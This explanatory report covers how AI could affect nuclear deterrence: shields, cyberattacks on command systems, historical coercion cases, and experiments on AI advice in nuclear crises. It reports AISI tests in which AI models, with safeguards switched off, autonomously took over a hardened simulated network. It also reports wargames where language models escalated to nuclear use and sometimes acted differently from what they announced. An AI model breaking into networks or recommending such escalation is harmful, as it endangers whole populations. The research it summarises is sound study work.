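A shield against long-range ballistic missiles would not stop every nuclear weapon. Russia has developed several others with American defences in mind. Poseidon is a nuclear-powered underwater drone that can supposedly travel thousands of miles. Burevestnik is a nuclear-powered cruise missile, which flies through the atmosphere instead of coasting through space. Russia also has gliders that manoeuvre on their way to the target. In 2021, China reportedly tested a glider that first entered orbit, which could let it approach from an unexpected direction. States can also use bombers, or fire short-range missiles from ships near an enemy's coast.

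Some of these weapons are slow, but retaliation does not have to be fast to deter an attack. An underwater drone travelling at 100 kilometres an hour would need two and a half days to cross 6,000 kilometres of ocean. A government that expected to lose its ports days after attacking would still have a strong reason not to attack. But the delay would give the attacker time to search for the drone, or to threaten further strikes unless its owner recalled it.

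A state could also smuggle nuclear bombs into an enemy's territory before a war. Winter-Levy compares this to Ukraine's 2025 attack on Russian airfields, which used drones that Ukrainian agents had smuggled deep into Russia. That attack shows that a state can move weapons past a large security service, but losing a nuclear bomb is far more dangerous than losing a drone. If the enemy found the bomb in peacetime, the discovery could start a war.

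A smuggled bomb deters only a government that suspects it is there, and that government will look for it. Smuggling is therefore more plausible as a last resort for a state that has lost confidence in its missiles than as a normal part of its arsenal. The state would also have to prepare before the enemy's first strike, because afterwards it might have few bombs left and no safe way to move them.

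### What an attack on command would have to achieve

An attacker that could keep the launch order from getting through would not need to shoot anything down. A cyberattack is the most plausible way to do this, but the attacker would have to reach several separate networks, including some with no connection to the internet. It would have to stay hidden in them while the owners repaired and replaced equipment, then block every route for the order at the same moment and keep those routes blocked long enough to stop the retaliation.

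How long is enough depends on the weapons.

| Weapons | How long the attacker would have to block the order | What ends the danger to the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles in silos and bombers at their bases | Up to half an hour | Its own warheads arrive |
| Mobile launchers | Hours or days | It finds and destroys them |
| Submarines at sea | Possibly weeks or months | It finds them, or they have to return to port |

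A cyberattack is most useful against a state that relies on launch on warning. Pimpale thinks that AI is unlikely to let an attacker hack a warning system outright but could find flaws that would confuse the system, delay it or make officers doubt it. Ten minutes of doubt could keep missiles in their silos until the attacker's warheads arrived, but would make almost no difference to a submarine crew.

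States protect themselves mainly by having many ways to send an order. The parts of the American command system use different frequencies and software, and some older equipment may not be digital. Aircraft also serve as command posts, and the curvature of the Earth hides them from distant ground radars.

Suppose an order can reach a submarine by six independent routes, and the attacker has a 90 per cent chance of blocking each. Its chance of blocking all six is 53 per cent. With 12 routes, the chance falls to 28 per cent. But if all the routes depend on the same piece of software, a single flaw could block all of them, and the chance could return to 90 per cent. A government that replaced a collection of old equipment with one modern system might therefore make its communications easier to cut in a war, even while making them more reliable on ordinary days.

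The attacker could practise only on an imperfect copy of the enemy's network, so it could not know in advance whether its plan would work. Trying the attack on the real network could look like the start of a first strike. Even secret access is dangerous, because a government that found an intruder in its nuclear network might not be able to tell espionage from preparation for war. If the enemy did not respond during a real attack, the attacker could not be sure whether it had blocked the order to retaliate or the enemy was waiting.

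### What AI did to a simulated network

AI has become much better at breaking into ordinary networks. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests this on "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model tries to take over. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that two OpenAI models have taken over the institute's hardest network, Zero Energy, without human help.

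Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the Zero Energy range with the security company SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The designers did not plant a weakness for the models to find, though earlier ranges had contained one.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
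|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | — | — |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The two successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. AISI's chief executive said his team had expected the network to hold out for much longer.

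The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally restrict hacking, and its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) emphasises that the results do not apply where those safeguards are working. No security staff were trying to stop the attack, and a mistake in setting up the network gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. AISI has also said that its earlier ranges did not penalise setting off alerts, which an intruder in a nuclear network would have to worry about.

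The results are strong evidence that careful design no longer protects a company network from the best models when nobody is actively defending it. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the National Cyber Security Centre responded by urging organisations to revisit their risk assessments. The results matter for nuclear security because arms manufacturers, maintenance companies and military offices also use ordinary networks. An intruder in those networks could learn about nuclear equipment or look for a way to tamper with parts before they are installed.

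The results are much weaker evidence about nuclear command. A model cannot explore a network it has no connection to, and some of the equipment may be so old or secret that the model was not trained on anything similar. AISI's models could try again after a failure for a few hundred dollars, while an attacker starting a nuclear war would have one chance. Even 12 successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78 per cent on the same network under the same conditions.

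Rapid progress is a reason not to rely too heavily on these differences. In eight months, models went from completing an attack on a small, weakly defended network to completing one on a hardened network. Defenders can use the same models to look for flaws in their own systems, with the advantage of full access to the equipment. But after finding a flaw, armed forces may need years to replace the faulty component in a submarine or satellite, and some satellites cannot be repaired at all.

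### Retaliation without new orders

Some states have arrangements that would allow retaliation even if an attacker destroyed the government and cut its communications. Each new British prime minister writes identical letters by hand to the commanders of the country's four missile submarines. Each letter stays locked in a safe on board, and the commander opens it only after concluding that an attack has destroyed the country and that nobody in government is left to give orders. The prime minister's reported options include ordering the commander to retaliate or hold back, leaving the decision to the commander, and putting the submarine under an ally's command.

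Only the prime minister knows what the letter says, and officials destroy it unread when the prime minister leaves office. An attacker that cut every link to the submarine would therefore still not know whether the letter ordered retaliation. If there were an even chance that it did, a complete blackout would only halve the risk to the attacker.

In some accounts, the Soviet Union's Perimeter system, also known as Dead Hand, was only partly automatic. Leaders would switch it on during a crisis, and its sensors would look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If they detected any and the system had lost contact with the high command, authority to launch would pass to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could fire rockets that would fly over the surviving forces and transmit the launch order to them. In 2011, the commander of Russia's missile forces said the system was still in service.

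Perimeter makes an attack on communications less attractive because losing contact with the high command is one of the conditions for using it. An attacker that cut the links would be helping to activate the system. It would have to disable Perimeter too, without knowing exactly how it works today.

Crews that can launch without a signal from outside could act on a wrong conclusion if their communications failed by accident.

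### When partial measures combine

An attacker would probably combine a first strike with a shield and an attack on the rival's command system. Suppose that the strike destroys nine in ten of the rival's 250 warheads, leaving 25, as before. Suppose also that a cyberattack has an even chance of stopping each surviving crew from receiving its order, and that the shield has a 90 per cent chance of stopping each warhead. The chance that the attacker suffers no damage depends heavily on where the 25 warheads are.

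| What the attacker uses after the first strike | Chance that none arrives if all 25 are on one submarine | Chance that none arrives if they are on 25 separate launchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack only | 50% | About 1 in 34 million |
| Shield only | 7% | 7% |
| Both | 54% | 28% |

If the attacker uses both the cyberattack and the shield, an average of 1.25 warheads arrive in either case. Against separate launchers, the cyberattack is almost useless alone but makes the shield four times as likely to stop every warhead. Against the submarine, the result depends mostly on whether a single crew receives its order, and a letter of last resort could make the cyberattack much less effective than assumed in the table.

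The measures can also help each other, which the calculation leaves out. Many missiles launched together can overwhelm interceptors in orbit, but other interceptors move into the gaps in coverage after about 200 seconds. If a cyberattack prevented scattered launchers from firing at the same time, far fewer interceptors could stop the missiles one by one. Submartine missiles would be harder to stop this way, because a submarine's crew can fire them all from one place without coordinating with anyone. In 1991, a Soviet submarine launched 16 missiles in less than four minutes.

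Space-based interceptors could also destroy satellites, including those that provide early warning and carry orders. A government might therefore see another country's shield as preparation for an attack on its command system, whatever the shield's owner intended. China has a related reason to worry about American interceptors on ships. The physicists note that the United States plans to have far more interceptors than the number of Chinese missiles likely to survive a first strike. China may have built its new silos partly in response to these plans.

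But one measure could also make another fail. A cyberattack on warning systems would have to begin before the attacker's warheads arrived, and a victim that noticed the cyberattack might launch its silo missiles immediately. Suppose this put another 100 warheads in the air, so that the shield faced 125 instead of 25. If it still stopped 90 per cent, 12 or 13 would arrive on average, and the chance of stopping them all would be about two in a million.

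## Can a richer or better-armed state coerce a nuclear one?

The argument for growth and conventional strength depends on the claim that a state far enough ahead in wealth or arms can get its way with a nuclear-armed rival. This claim can be partly tested against history. Strategists use "compellence" for threats meant to make a state change what it is doing. Compellence is usually harder than deterrence because a state that gives in has to surrender something it already has, often in public.

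### Four unequal rivalries

| Rivalry | Economic lead | What the richer side gained | What it failed to get |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and South Korea against North Korea, today | About 950 times | Wide international sanctions | North Korean disarmament |
| United States against Russia, today | 12 to 14 times | A Ukraine able to keep fighting | Russian withdrawal from Ukraine |
| United States against the Soviet Union, 1945–49 | About 3 times, plus a nuclear monopoly | An end to the Berlin blockade, after an airlift | Soviet withdrawal from Eastern Europe |
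| United States against the Soviet Union, 1980s | 2 to 3 times | Arms-reduction treaties and, by 1990, a reunified Germany | Nuclear disarmament |

Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the United States and South Korea together have a 1,000-fold economic advantage over North Korea, which is about right. South Korea's central bank estimates that North Korea's national income was about $34 billion in 2025, or 1.8 per cent of the South's, The Korea Times (2026) reports. The American economy produces a little over $30 trillion a year and the South Korean one almost $2 trillion, so the ratio is about 950. Winter-Levy's 15-fold figure for the American lead over Russia is slightly high at recent exchange rates. Adjusted for lower Russian prices, the lead is only about fourfold, and this figure better reflects how many soldiers and shells Russia can afford.

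North Korea has resisted American pressure for decades, starting long before its first nuclear test in 2006. In 1968 it seized an American intelligence ship, the Pueblo, and kept it despite American threats. North Korea had artillery within range of Seoul and an alliance with China then, and it still has both, so nuclear weapons are only part of the explanation. Rich states also lose to poor ones without nuclear weapons, as the United States did in Vietnam and Afghanistan.

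North Korea is better evidence that a basic deterrent is cheap, since a country with about a thousandth of its opponents' income has built one. Parts of its economy also kept growing despite the sanctions, with construction up 6.3 per cent in 2025.

NATO and Russia have both held back over Ukraine. NATO countries increased their military aid in steps small enough to avoid a Russian escalation, and Russia avoided attacking NATO territory, although it treats arms shipments as targets once they enter Ukraine. American and European wealth has therefore greatly increased Russia's losses from the invasion without forcing it to leave.

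The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949, but it never used this monopoly to dictate Soviet policy. According to Winter-Levy, its leaders did not think the public would tolerate a pre-emptive nuclear strike, and did not want to start another war or be seen as the aggressor. President Truman never threatened to drop the bomb to get Soviet troops out of Iran in 1946, though he suggested in his memoirs that such a threat had made them leave. Perkovich (2017) notes this in *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, a review of a book by the political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann.

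American restraint during the nuclear monopoly is weak evidence about how a future state leading in AI would act, because the American advantage was far from decisive. The United States had about nine bombs in 1946 and 50 in 1948, while the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe. A state with better odds might decide differently, especially if it remembered that the American monopoly lasted only four years.

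The Soviet collapse is the best evidence that a richer state can coerce a nuclear one. American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union spent 15 to 17 per cent of its output on its armed forces in the mid-1980s, compared with about 6 per cent in the United States. The Soviet Union then gave up its Eastern European allies and accepted a reunified Germany inside NATO, which no threat had persuaded it to do. But oil prices had also fallen, the economy had stagnated and nationalist movements were growing. Historians disagree about how much the arms race contributed.

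Some of the pressure came as offers of money rather than coercion. West Germany agreed to pay 12 billion marks, and to lend another 3 billion interest-free, to help the Soviet Union bring its troops home. A very rich state that leads in AI could likewise buy concessions from a poor government, even one with a nuclear deterrent.

The size of a rival's economic lead is a poor predictor of whether a nuclear state will collapse. The Soviet Union was at a two- or threefold disadvantage before it collapsed, while North Korea has survived a disadvantage hundreds of times larger.

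### What the statistics measure

Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, argue that nuclear weapons are uniquely poor instruments of compellence. In their 2017 book, they test this on 210 occasions between 1918 and 2001 when one state demanded that another change the status quo and threatened to use force. They count a threat as successful if the target complied before the challenger had to carry it out.

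Nuclear states succeeded in coercing their opponents 20 per cent of the time, and other states 32 per cent. When only the challenger had nuclear weapons, it succeeded 16 per cent of the time. In the 348 territorial disputes the book also examines, nuclear states won concessions in 35 per cent of cases and other states in 36 per cent.

Nuclear states made only 50 of the 210 threats, so the gap between 20 and 32 per cent could well be due to chance. Perkovich points out that three of the nuclear states' ten successes are the same event, in which the United States, France and Britain all demanded that Serbia withdraw its heavy artillery from Sarajevo. Counting it once lowers the success rate to 8 in 48, or 17 per cent.

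Sechser and Fuhrmann offer three explanations. A nuclear attack is useless for seizing territory or changing a government's policy. It would also do the attacker enormous political and economic harm. And the challenger usually cares less about the dispute than the target does, because people fight harder to keep what they have than to gain something new. Only the last explanation applies fully to a state that leads in AI and has superior conventional forces, because drones and robots can seize territory and using them would not break the taboo against nuclear weapons.

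The study is about whether nuclear states can coerce others, so it offers only indirect evidence on whether others can coerce them. Many of the challengers were much richer and better armed than their targets, and their threats still failed. But a stronger state can still get its way by force after a threat fails. Argentina ignored a British demand to leave the Falkland Islands in 1982, Iraq ignored an American demand to leave Kuwait in 1990, and both lost the wars that followed. Invading a nuclear state to enforce a demand would be far more dangerous.

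Success rates can also hide the effect of power, because strong states may demand more. If a strong state demands provinces and a weak state demands villages, and each gets its way three times in ten, their success rates are identical but the strong state gains much more. Weak targets may also give in before anyone makes a formal threat, and those cases never enter the data. Reviewers in H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15* argue that ambitious states and states in dangerous regions are more likely to build nuclear weapons, which could bias any comparison with other states.

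Matthew Kroenig, another political scientist, reached a different conclusion in 2013 after studying 20 crises in which both sides had nuclear weapons. He found that the side with the larger arsenal was more likely to win. This fits Fearon's comparison of a nuclear crisis to an auction, since a side that expects to suffer less can bid higher. If Kroenig is right, even a partial shield could give an AI leader leverage.

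In *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority, Part III*, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013) criticise Kroenig's evidence that nuclear superiority helps states win crises. Kroenig divided 20 crises into 26 pairs of opponents and counted each pair twice, once as a victory for one side and once as a defeat for the other, which produced 52 observations. He also compared Britain's arsenal with the Soviet one as if Britain had no American protection. When Sechser and Fuhrmann accounted for alliances, the effect of nuclear superiority disappeared.

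They also question what Kroenig counts as a victory. In 1964 the United States helped fly Belgian paratroopers into Congo to rescue hostages from Soviet-backed rebels. Kroenig's data list this as an American victory over the Soviet Union, although the United States made no demands of the Soviets and won no concessions from them.

In *Survivability Not Superiority*, Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev reanalysed the same data and found that an arsenal's ability to survive an attack seemed to matter more than its size. That would support the idea that a secure second strike protects a weaker state, but they warn against drawing strong conclusions from so few cases.

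Kroenig in turn called Sechser and Fuhrmann's results "bizarre", because in their data neither conventional strength nor the stakes of a crisis predicted who would win. They replied that Kroenig's own study had found the same thing. In both studies, the side with stronger conventional forces did not reliably win, which is their most relevant shared finding for the question of AI. This does not prove that conventional strength is useless, because the way states choose their demands could explain the result.

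Downes and Glaser argue in *Compelling with the Bomb* (2024) that both camps rely on crises in which nuclear weapons played no part. They define a nuclear compellent threat as a demand for change backed by an open or implied threat to use a nuclear weapon. They find only ten such threats since 1945 and consider three plausible successes: the American threat to Japan in 1945, the second of two Soviet threats to China in 1969, and the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962.

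They explain the results by whether the target saw the threat coming. If a state enters a crisis knowing what its rival can do, it has already decided that the issue is worth the risk, so the rival's known advantages will not make it back down. The outcome then depends on whether either side learns during the crisis that the other cares more than it had thought. An unexpected weapon is different because the target has not yet taken it into account. By this reasoning, a sudden advance in AI could give a state more leverage than a much larger lead built up over decades. The clearest example is Japan in 1945, but Japan had no nuclear weapons and was already losing the war.

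### When conventional threats have worked

*Threading the Needle* (2025), an article in the Texas National Security Review, identifies 13 occasions when one nuclear state tried to compel another by threatening a limited conventional defeat, and five of the attempts succeeded. According to the article, the challenger needs a conventional operation that can achieve its aim without crossing the lines that might lead to nuclear war, and a strong second-strike capability, so that the target cannot credibly threaten to respond with nuclear weapons.

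Two crises between India and Pakistan illustrate the first condition. In 1999 Pakistani troops occupied mountain posts in the Kargil area, on the Indian side of the line that divides Kashmir. India sent infantry and later aircraft to retake them but ordered both to stay on its own side of the line. By early July India was clearly winning, and Pakistan withdrew rather than widen the war.

In December 2001, gunmen from two militant groups attacked India's parliament. India mobilised more than 500,000 troops for eight months and demanded that Pakistan hand over 20 suspects, close training camps and stop militants from entering Kashmir. The two countries' arsenals were much the same as in 1999, but this time India had no suitable limited operation to carry out. A retired Indian admiral wrote that the army had no helicopter that could carry more than four men. Taking even a small part of Pakistan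 would have required at least four to six weeks of war. Pakistan promised to curb the militants but only partly complied, and it did not hand over the suspects.

The comparison is suggestive, but India's demands also differed. In 1999 it wanted back a strip of land that it was already recapturing. In 2001 it wanted Pakistan to abandon a long-standing policy, which is harder to do than giving up land and easier to fake.

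The second condition helps explain why the Soviet Union failed to push Western forces out of Berlin. American officials knew they could not defend the city with conventional forces. But in 1961 the Soviet Union had only four operational launch sites for intercontinental missiles, which made American nuclear threats more believable. In April the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, dismissed the idea that any Western statesman would start a nuclear war over Berlin. By August, after a speech by President Kennedy, he was telling his allies that war was possible. He dropped his ultimatum and built the Berlin Wall.

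*Threading the Needle* counts the 1961 Berlin ultimatum as a failure, but the data that Kroenig used record the crisis as a Soviet victory. Both codings are defensible, since Khrushchev stopped East Germans from fleeing but did not get West Berlin. Because there are so few crises, a handful of such choices can change a study's conclusion.

In the Cuban missile crisis, the United States had overwhelming local forces and a strong nuclear deterrent. One official estimated that at least 483 American nuclear weapons would survive an all-out Soviet attack. The threat of an invasion helped persuade Khrushchev to remove his missiles. Yet Kennedy was so worried about retaliation against Berlin or Turkey that he was prepared to accept a public missile trade, and he secretly promised to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. Preble and Ruiz (2026) conclude in *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn’t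 Matter* that leaders in this crisis and three others saw nuclear superiority as irrelevant or, at worst, as a source of dangerous pressure. The Berlin evidence suggests that this goes too far, because Khrushchev took American nuclear threats seriously when his own long-range force was weak.

All five successes met both conditions, and none of the eight failures met both. This perfect fit is weak evidence, because it is hard to judge whether a military option was good enough without being influenced by how the crisis ended. Two of the cases also concern the war in Ukraine, which was still going on.

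AI could make the first condition easier to meet. In 2002, India lacked a quick and precise way to strike across the border, and autonomous drones and better targeting might provide one. However, a weaker state can respond by spreading out its nuclear weapons and giving local commanders authority to fire them early in a crisis. That makes even a limited attack more likely to end in nuclear war.

### Attacks that drew no nuclear reply

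Governments have also attacked nuclear states directly. In June 2025, Ukrainian agents hid short-range drones in cargo trucks near Russian bomber bases, some of them thousands of kilometres from Ukraine, and launched them remotely over Russia's mobile phone network. Ukraine says it hit 41 aircraft, including some used for nuclear command, and destroyed at least ten bombers. Kristensen and Korda's estimates imply that Russia lost about seven bombers. According to Gottemoeller's article in Foreign Affairs, Russia responded with 400 drones and 40 missiles against Kyiv and did not repeat its nuclear threats, although its doctrine allows a nuclear response to attacks of this kind.

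There have been other such cases. Ukrainian troops crossed into Russia's Kursk region in August 2024 and held part of it for months. Iran has repeatedly fired missiles at Israel, and in March 2026 it targeted the Dimona reactor, which is central to Israel's nuclear programme. When India struck Pakistani bases suspected of having nuclear missions in 2025, Pakistan also retaliated only with conventional weapons.

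The evidence better supports the narrow conclusion that the threat of nuclear retaliation never reliably deterred attacks like these than Gottemoeller's conclusion that nuclear deterrence is weakening. Russia, Israel and Pakistan could all respond with conventional weapons, and all three could still retaliate with nuclear ones after their losses. Gottemoeller accepts that traditional deterrence theory still holds between Russia and NATO.

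The closest call seems to have come in the early months of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. According to Gottemoeller, President Putin apparently came near to ordering a tactical nuclear strike when Ukrainian forces were routing Russian troops in the south-east. His generals advised against it, and China and India publicly pressed him to hold back. If this account is right, the rout brought Russia closer to using nuclear weapons than the loss of several strategic bombers did.

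The attacks show that the threshold is higher than Russian doctrine implied, but not where it lies. Attackers choose targets they expect to get away with hitting, and nobody has tried to overthrow the government of a major nuclear power by force. There are also too few cases to be reassuring. Even if ten comparable attacks had drawn no nuclear reply, the risk could be as high as 26 per cent per attack, because at that rate ten attacks in a row would still have a 5 per cent chance of drawing no nuclear reply.

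An attack by an AI leader would also look different to its victim. Russia had little reason to fear that Ukraine would conquer it or destroy all its missiles. If the United States had attacked the same bombers, Russian leaders might have thought that a disarming first strike was under way. But Russia would have had a stronger reason to hold back, because the United States, unlike Ukraine, could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

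### How far the record applies to AI

The economic gap between North Korea and its opponents is already larger than the gap AI could open between major powers under most forecasts, yet those opponents have not been able to dictate to North Korea. This is strong evidence that extra wealth would not automatically let an AI leader dictate to a nuclear rival. It is weaker evidence about a leader that spent much of that wealth on overcoming one rival's forces, because the United States has many other uses for its money and China has helped North Korea survive.

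A gap in military technology could be more dangerous to a nuclear state than a gap in wealth. North Korea is very poor, but a nuclear warhead on a long-range missile is still hard to stop, so its older technology is enough to deter attack. If AI led to cheap, effective interceptors, those missiles would lose much of their deterrent value. No nuclear state has yet faced an opponent with that kind of advantage.

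The conventional cases are better evidence about small demands than about large ones. India in 1999 and the United States in 1962 each wanted to reverse something their rival had done in the previous few months. Neither demanded the rival's own territory or a change in its government. AI might make successes of this kind more common, but nothing in the historical record suggests that a state with a secure deterrent would give up a vital interest because its opponent had better drones.

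A state with a weak nuclear deterrent may be easier to coerce. In 1961 Khrushchev could have killed a great many people, particularly in Western Europe, and his conventional forces around Berlin were stronger than NATO's. He still dropped his ultimatum when he came to believe the United States might go to war. If AI left a modern nuclear state with as few reliable long-range missiles as he had, its leaders might also back down in a dispute, even if no one attempted a first strike.

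## What experiments show about AI in nuclear crises

Nuclear crises have been rare, and there is no public record of a leader relying on an AI adviser in one, so researchers have simulated them. Some experiments put a language model in charge of a state. Others test how people respond to a machine's advice or to a nuclear threat that a machine would carry out.

### Language models as national leaders

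*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) describes two wargame studies from 2024. Rivera and colleagues gave language models control of invented countries. Most of the models escalated suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a wargame between the United States and China that had no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario altered their choices. The models in both studies are now several generations old.

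In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) of King's College London tested newer models over much longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

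Payne reports that the models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and that at least one side threatened an all-out nuclear attack in 76 per cent. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of nuclear threats and attacks.

There were only three all-out nuclear attacks, and only one, by Gemini, was deliberate. In the other two, GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action and the game's accident rule turned it into an all-out attack. Under this rule, each nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of going further than the player intended. If the two sides make 20 such moves in a game, at a 10 per cent risk each, there is an 88 per cent chance of at least one accident. Accidents happened in 86 per cent of Payne's games. The forum post *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur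 by accident* criticises this part of the design. The rule can show how a model reacts to an accident, but not how often accidents happen, because Payne chose the rate.

Deadlines seemed to change GPT-5.2's behaviour the most. In games without a deadline, it crossed the tactical nuclear threshold only 17 per cent of the time and lost every game to the other models, which had learned that it would hold back. In games with a deadline, it crossed the threshold every time and won 75 per cent. However, those games also had different plots. In one, the players were told that "the side that strikes first will likely survive and dominate", and in another that defeat would end their nation's independence. Payne acknowledges that the experiment cannot fully separate the deadline's effect from the story's.

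The scoring also favoured escalation. The side that chose the more forceful action usually gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. All-out nuclear war counted as mutual destruction only if both sides chose it in the same turn, so a state could win by launching first. This rule removed the second strike, the main reason for a real government to hold back.

The 95 per cent figure may also be too high. Payne counts every action at or above a limited nuclear strike as tactical use, and this appears to include two higher steps at which a state only threatens an all-out attack.

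### The same model in different tests

Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the AI company Scale AI, asked AI models to make a single decision instead of playing a whole game. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about crises that could escalate. In each crisis scenario, a model advised one of the nine nuclear-armed states and chose whether to avoid escalation, threaten conventional force, use conventional force, threaten nuclear force, or use nuclear force. The researchers asked eight models every version of every question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers.

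Each of the eight models chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers about escalation, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8 to 22 per cent depending on the model. No people were tested, so the results don't show whether officials would make fewer threats in the same scenarios.

The models' advice depended on which country they were advising. On average, they chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31 per cent of the time for North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan and 10 per cent for the United States. Some of this difference may reflect real policy, since Pakistan does threaten to use nuclear weapons early in a war. When the researchers also told the models that the state's survival was in danger and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike as an option, the rate rose by 4 to 8 percentage points for three models and did not change significantly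 for the other five.

The models' answers also varied from run to run. For 24 per cent of the escalation questions, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. All five answers to a question matched only 43 per cent of the time. An official who asked only once would not see this variation.

In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), nine models advised a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a contest with a country that had no nuclear weapons. The experiment removed nearly every reason for restraint, since launching guaranteed victory without risk of retaliation and the instructions did not mention civilians or ethics. Five models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs under every condition.

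Claude Sonnet 4.6 was more sensitive to the conditions. When its side was already winning, it launched in 40 per cent of runs in English and none in Japanese. Telling it to write out its analysis in English raised the English rate to 93 per cent, but when it was told to reason in Japanese about the same English question instead, the rate was 37 per cent. Each condition had only 30 runs, but these differences are too large to be due to chance.

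The next table compares what GPT-5.2 and three versions of Claude Sonnet did in these experiments.

| Experiment | What the model had to do | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payne | Lead a state through a long crisis in which escalation gains territory | Crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in 64% of games | Version 4: 86% of games |
| Jensen and colleagues | Choose one of five responses to a crisis | Chose nuclear use in under 2% of answers | Version 4.5: never |
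| Touchent | Choose one move when launching guarantees victory | Launched in 93–100% of runs | Version 4.6: 40–97% in English, 0–90% in Japanese |

GPT-5.2's rate of nuclear use ranged from almost zero to almost 100 per cent across all three experiments. The rate therefore depends heavily on the task and is not a fixed tendency of the model.

It is hard to tell whether newer models are more restrained, because the rest of the setup changed along with the Claude version from one experiment to the next. None of the three researchers or teams ran successive versions of one model through the same test, and none tested GPT-6.2 Astra or other leading models of late 2026.

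### Where the escalation comes from

The models may have learned to escalate from what people have written. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, point out that the classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and that far less has been written about how to end a nuclear crisis or accept defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on others believing them. They express their doubts in private, so language models cannot learn from those doubts.

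Another possibility is that models escalate because the game gives them a reason to. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), League and Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, simulated a border crisis between two nuclear states. The AI players could write their own moves and set their own goals, and they avoided war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When the analysts told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the game ended in nuclear strikes. They ran each version only a few times, so the result is suggestive at best. They estimate that a proper test of the explanation would take a few hundred runs with one model.

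Touchent's results suggest that both explanations are partly right. Every model had the same instruction to win, but in two of the three English scenarios GPT-5.2 always launched and Claude Opus 4.6 never did, so differences between the models must matter as well as the goal. In the third scenario, where launching was the only way to avoid defeat, even Opus launched in 90 per cent of runs.

If goals matter this much, the way an official asks for advice could affect the answer. The same model might produce more dangerous options when asked how to win a confrontation than when asked how to end it.

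### How people treat a machine's advice

An AI recommendation is dangerous only if someone acts on it. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) studied how people respond to such advice in a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants tried to identify a military target, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. They showed automation bias if they gave up a correct answer because an algorithm disagreed, and the opposite, algorithm aversion, if they rejected good advice because it came from an algorithm.

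Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew almost nothing about AI to distrust it, people who knew a little to trust it too much, and people who knew a lot to judge it better. The results strongly supported this. An official with a little experience of AI might therefore be more easily misled by it than one with none.

Soldiers may be more careful than the public. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education on the same task. The cadets were less prone to automation bias. Their training may explain this, but the comparison cannot prove it. Fewer than half of the cadets invited took part, and those who did may have been unusually interested or conscientious. They were also students doing a short exercise, and most had never had to make such a decision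 in a war.

A larger study found that serving personnel trusted AI too little rather than too much. It tested a replica of a real AI targeting system on 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract quoted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). The participants showed strong algorithm aversion, especially when an attack was likely to harm many civilians. They became less averse when the system explained its recommendations. This helps when a recommendation is right, but a persuasive explanation could also lead people to follow a wrong one.

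Distrust of machines does not always prevent a disaster. In 1983 Petrov was right to doubt a computer that reported an attack. In 1988 the crew of the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. An officer who distrusts AI may ignore a false alarm, but may also ignore a program that correctly identifies a rocket as a harmless satellite launch.

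Much less evidence comes from nuclear scenarios. An undergraduate thesis, summarised in *AI-nuclear integration*, placed people and language models in a situation like Petrov's, with advice from an AI system, and reported automation bias in both. The European Leadership Network (2026) held a workshop in which military advisers and others worked through a simulated nuclear crisis with AI-assisted information. The workshop combined a prototype simulation with group discussions, so it is more useful for finding problems than for measuring how common they are.

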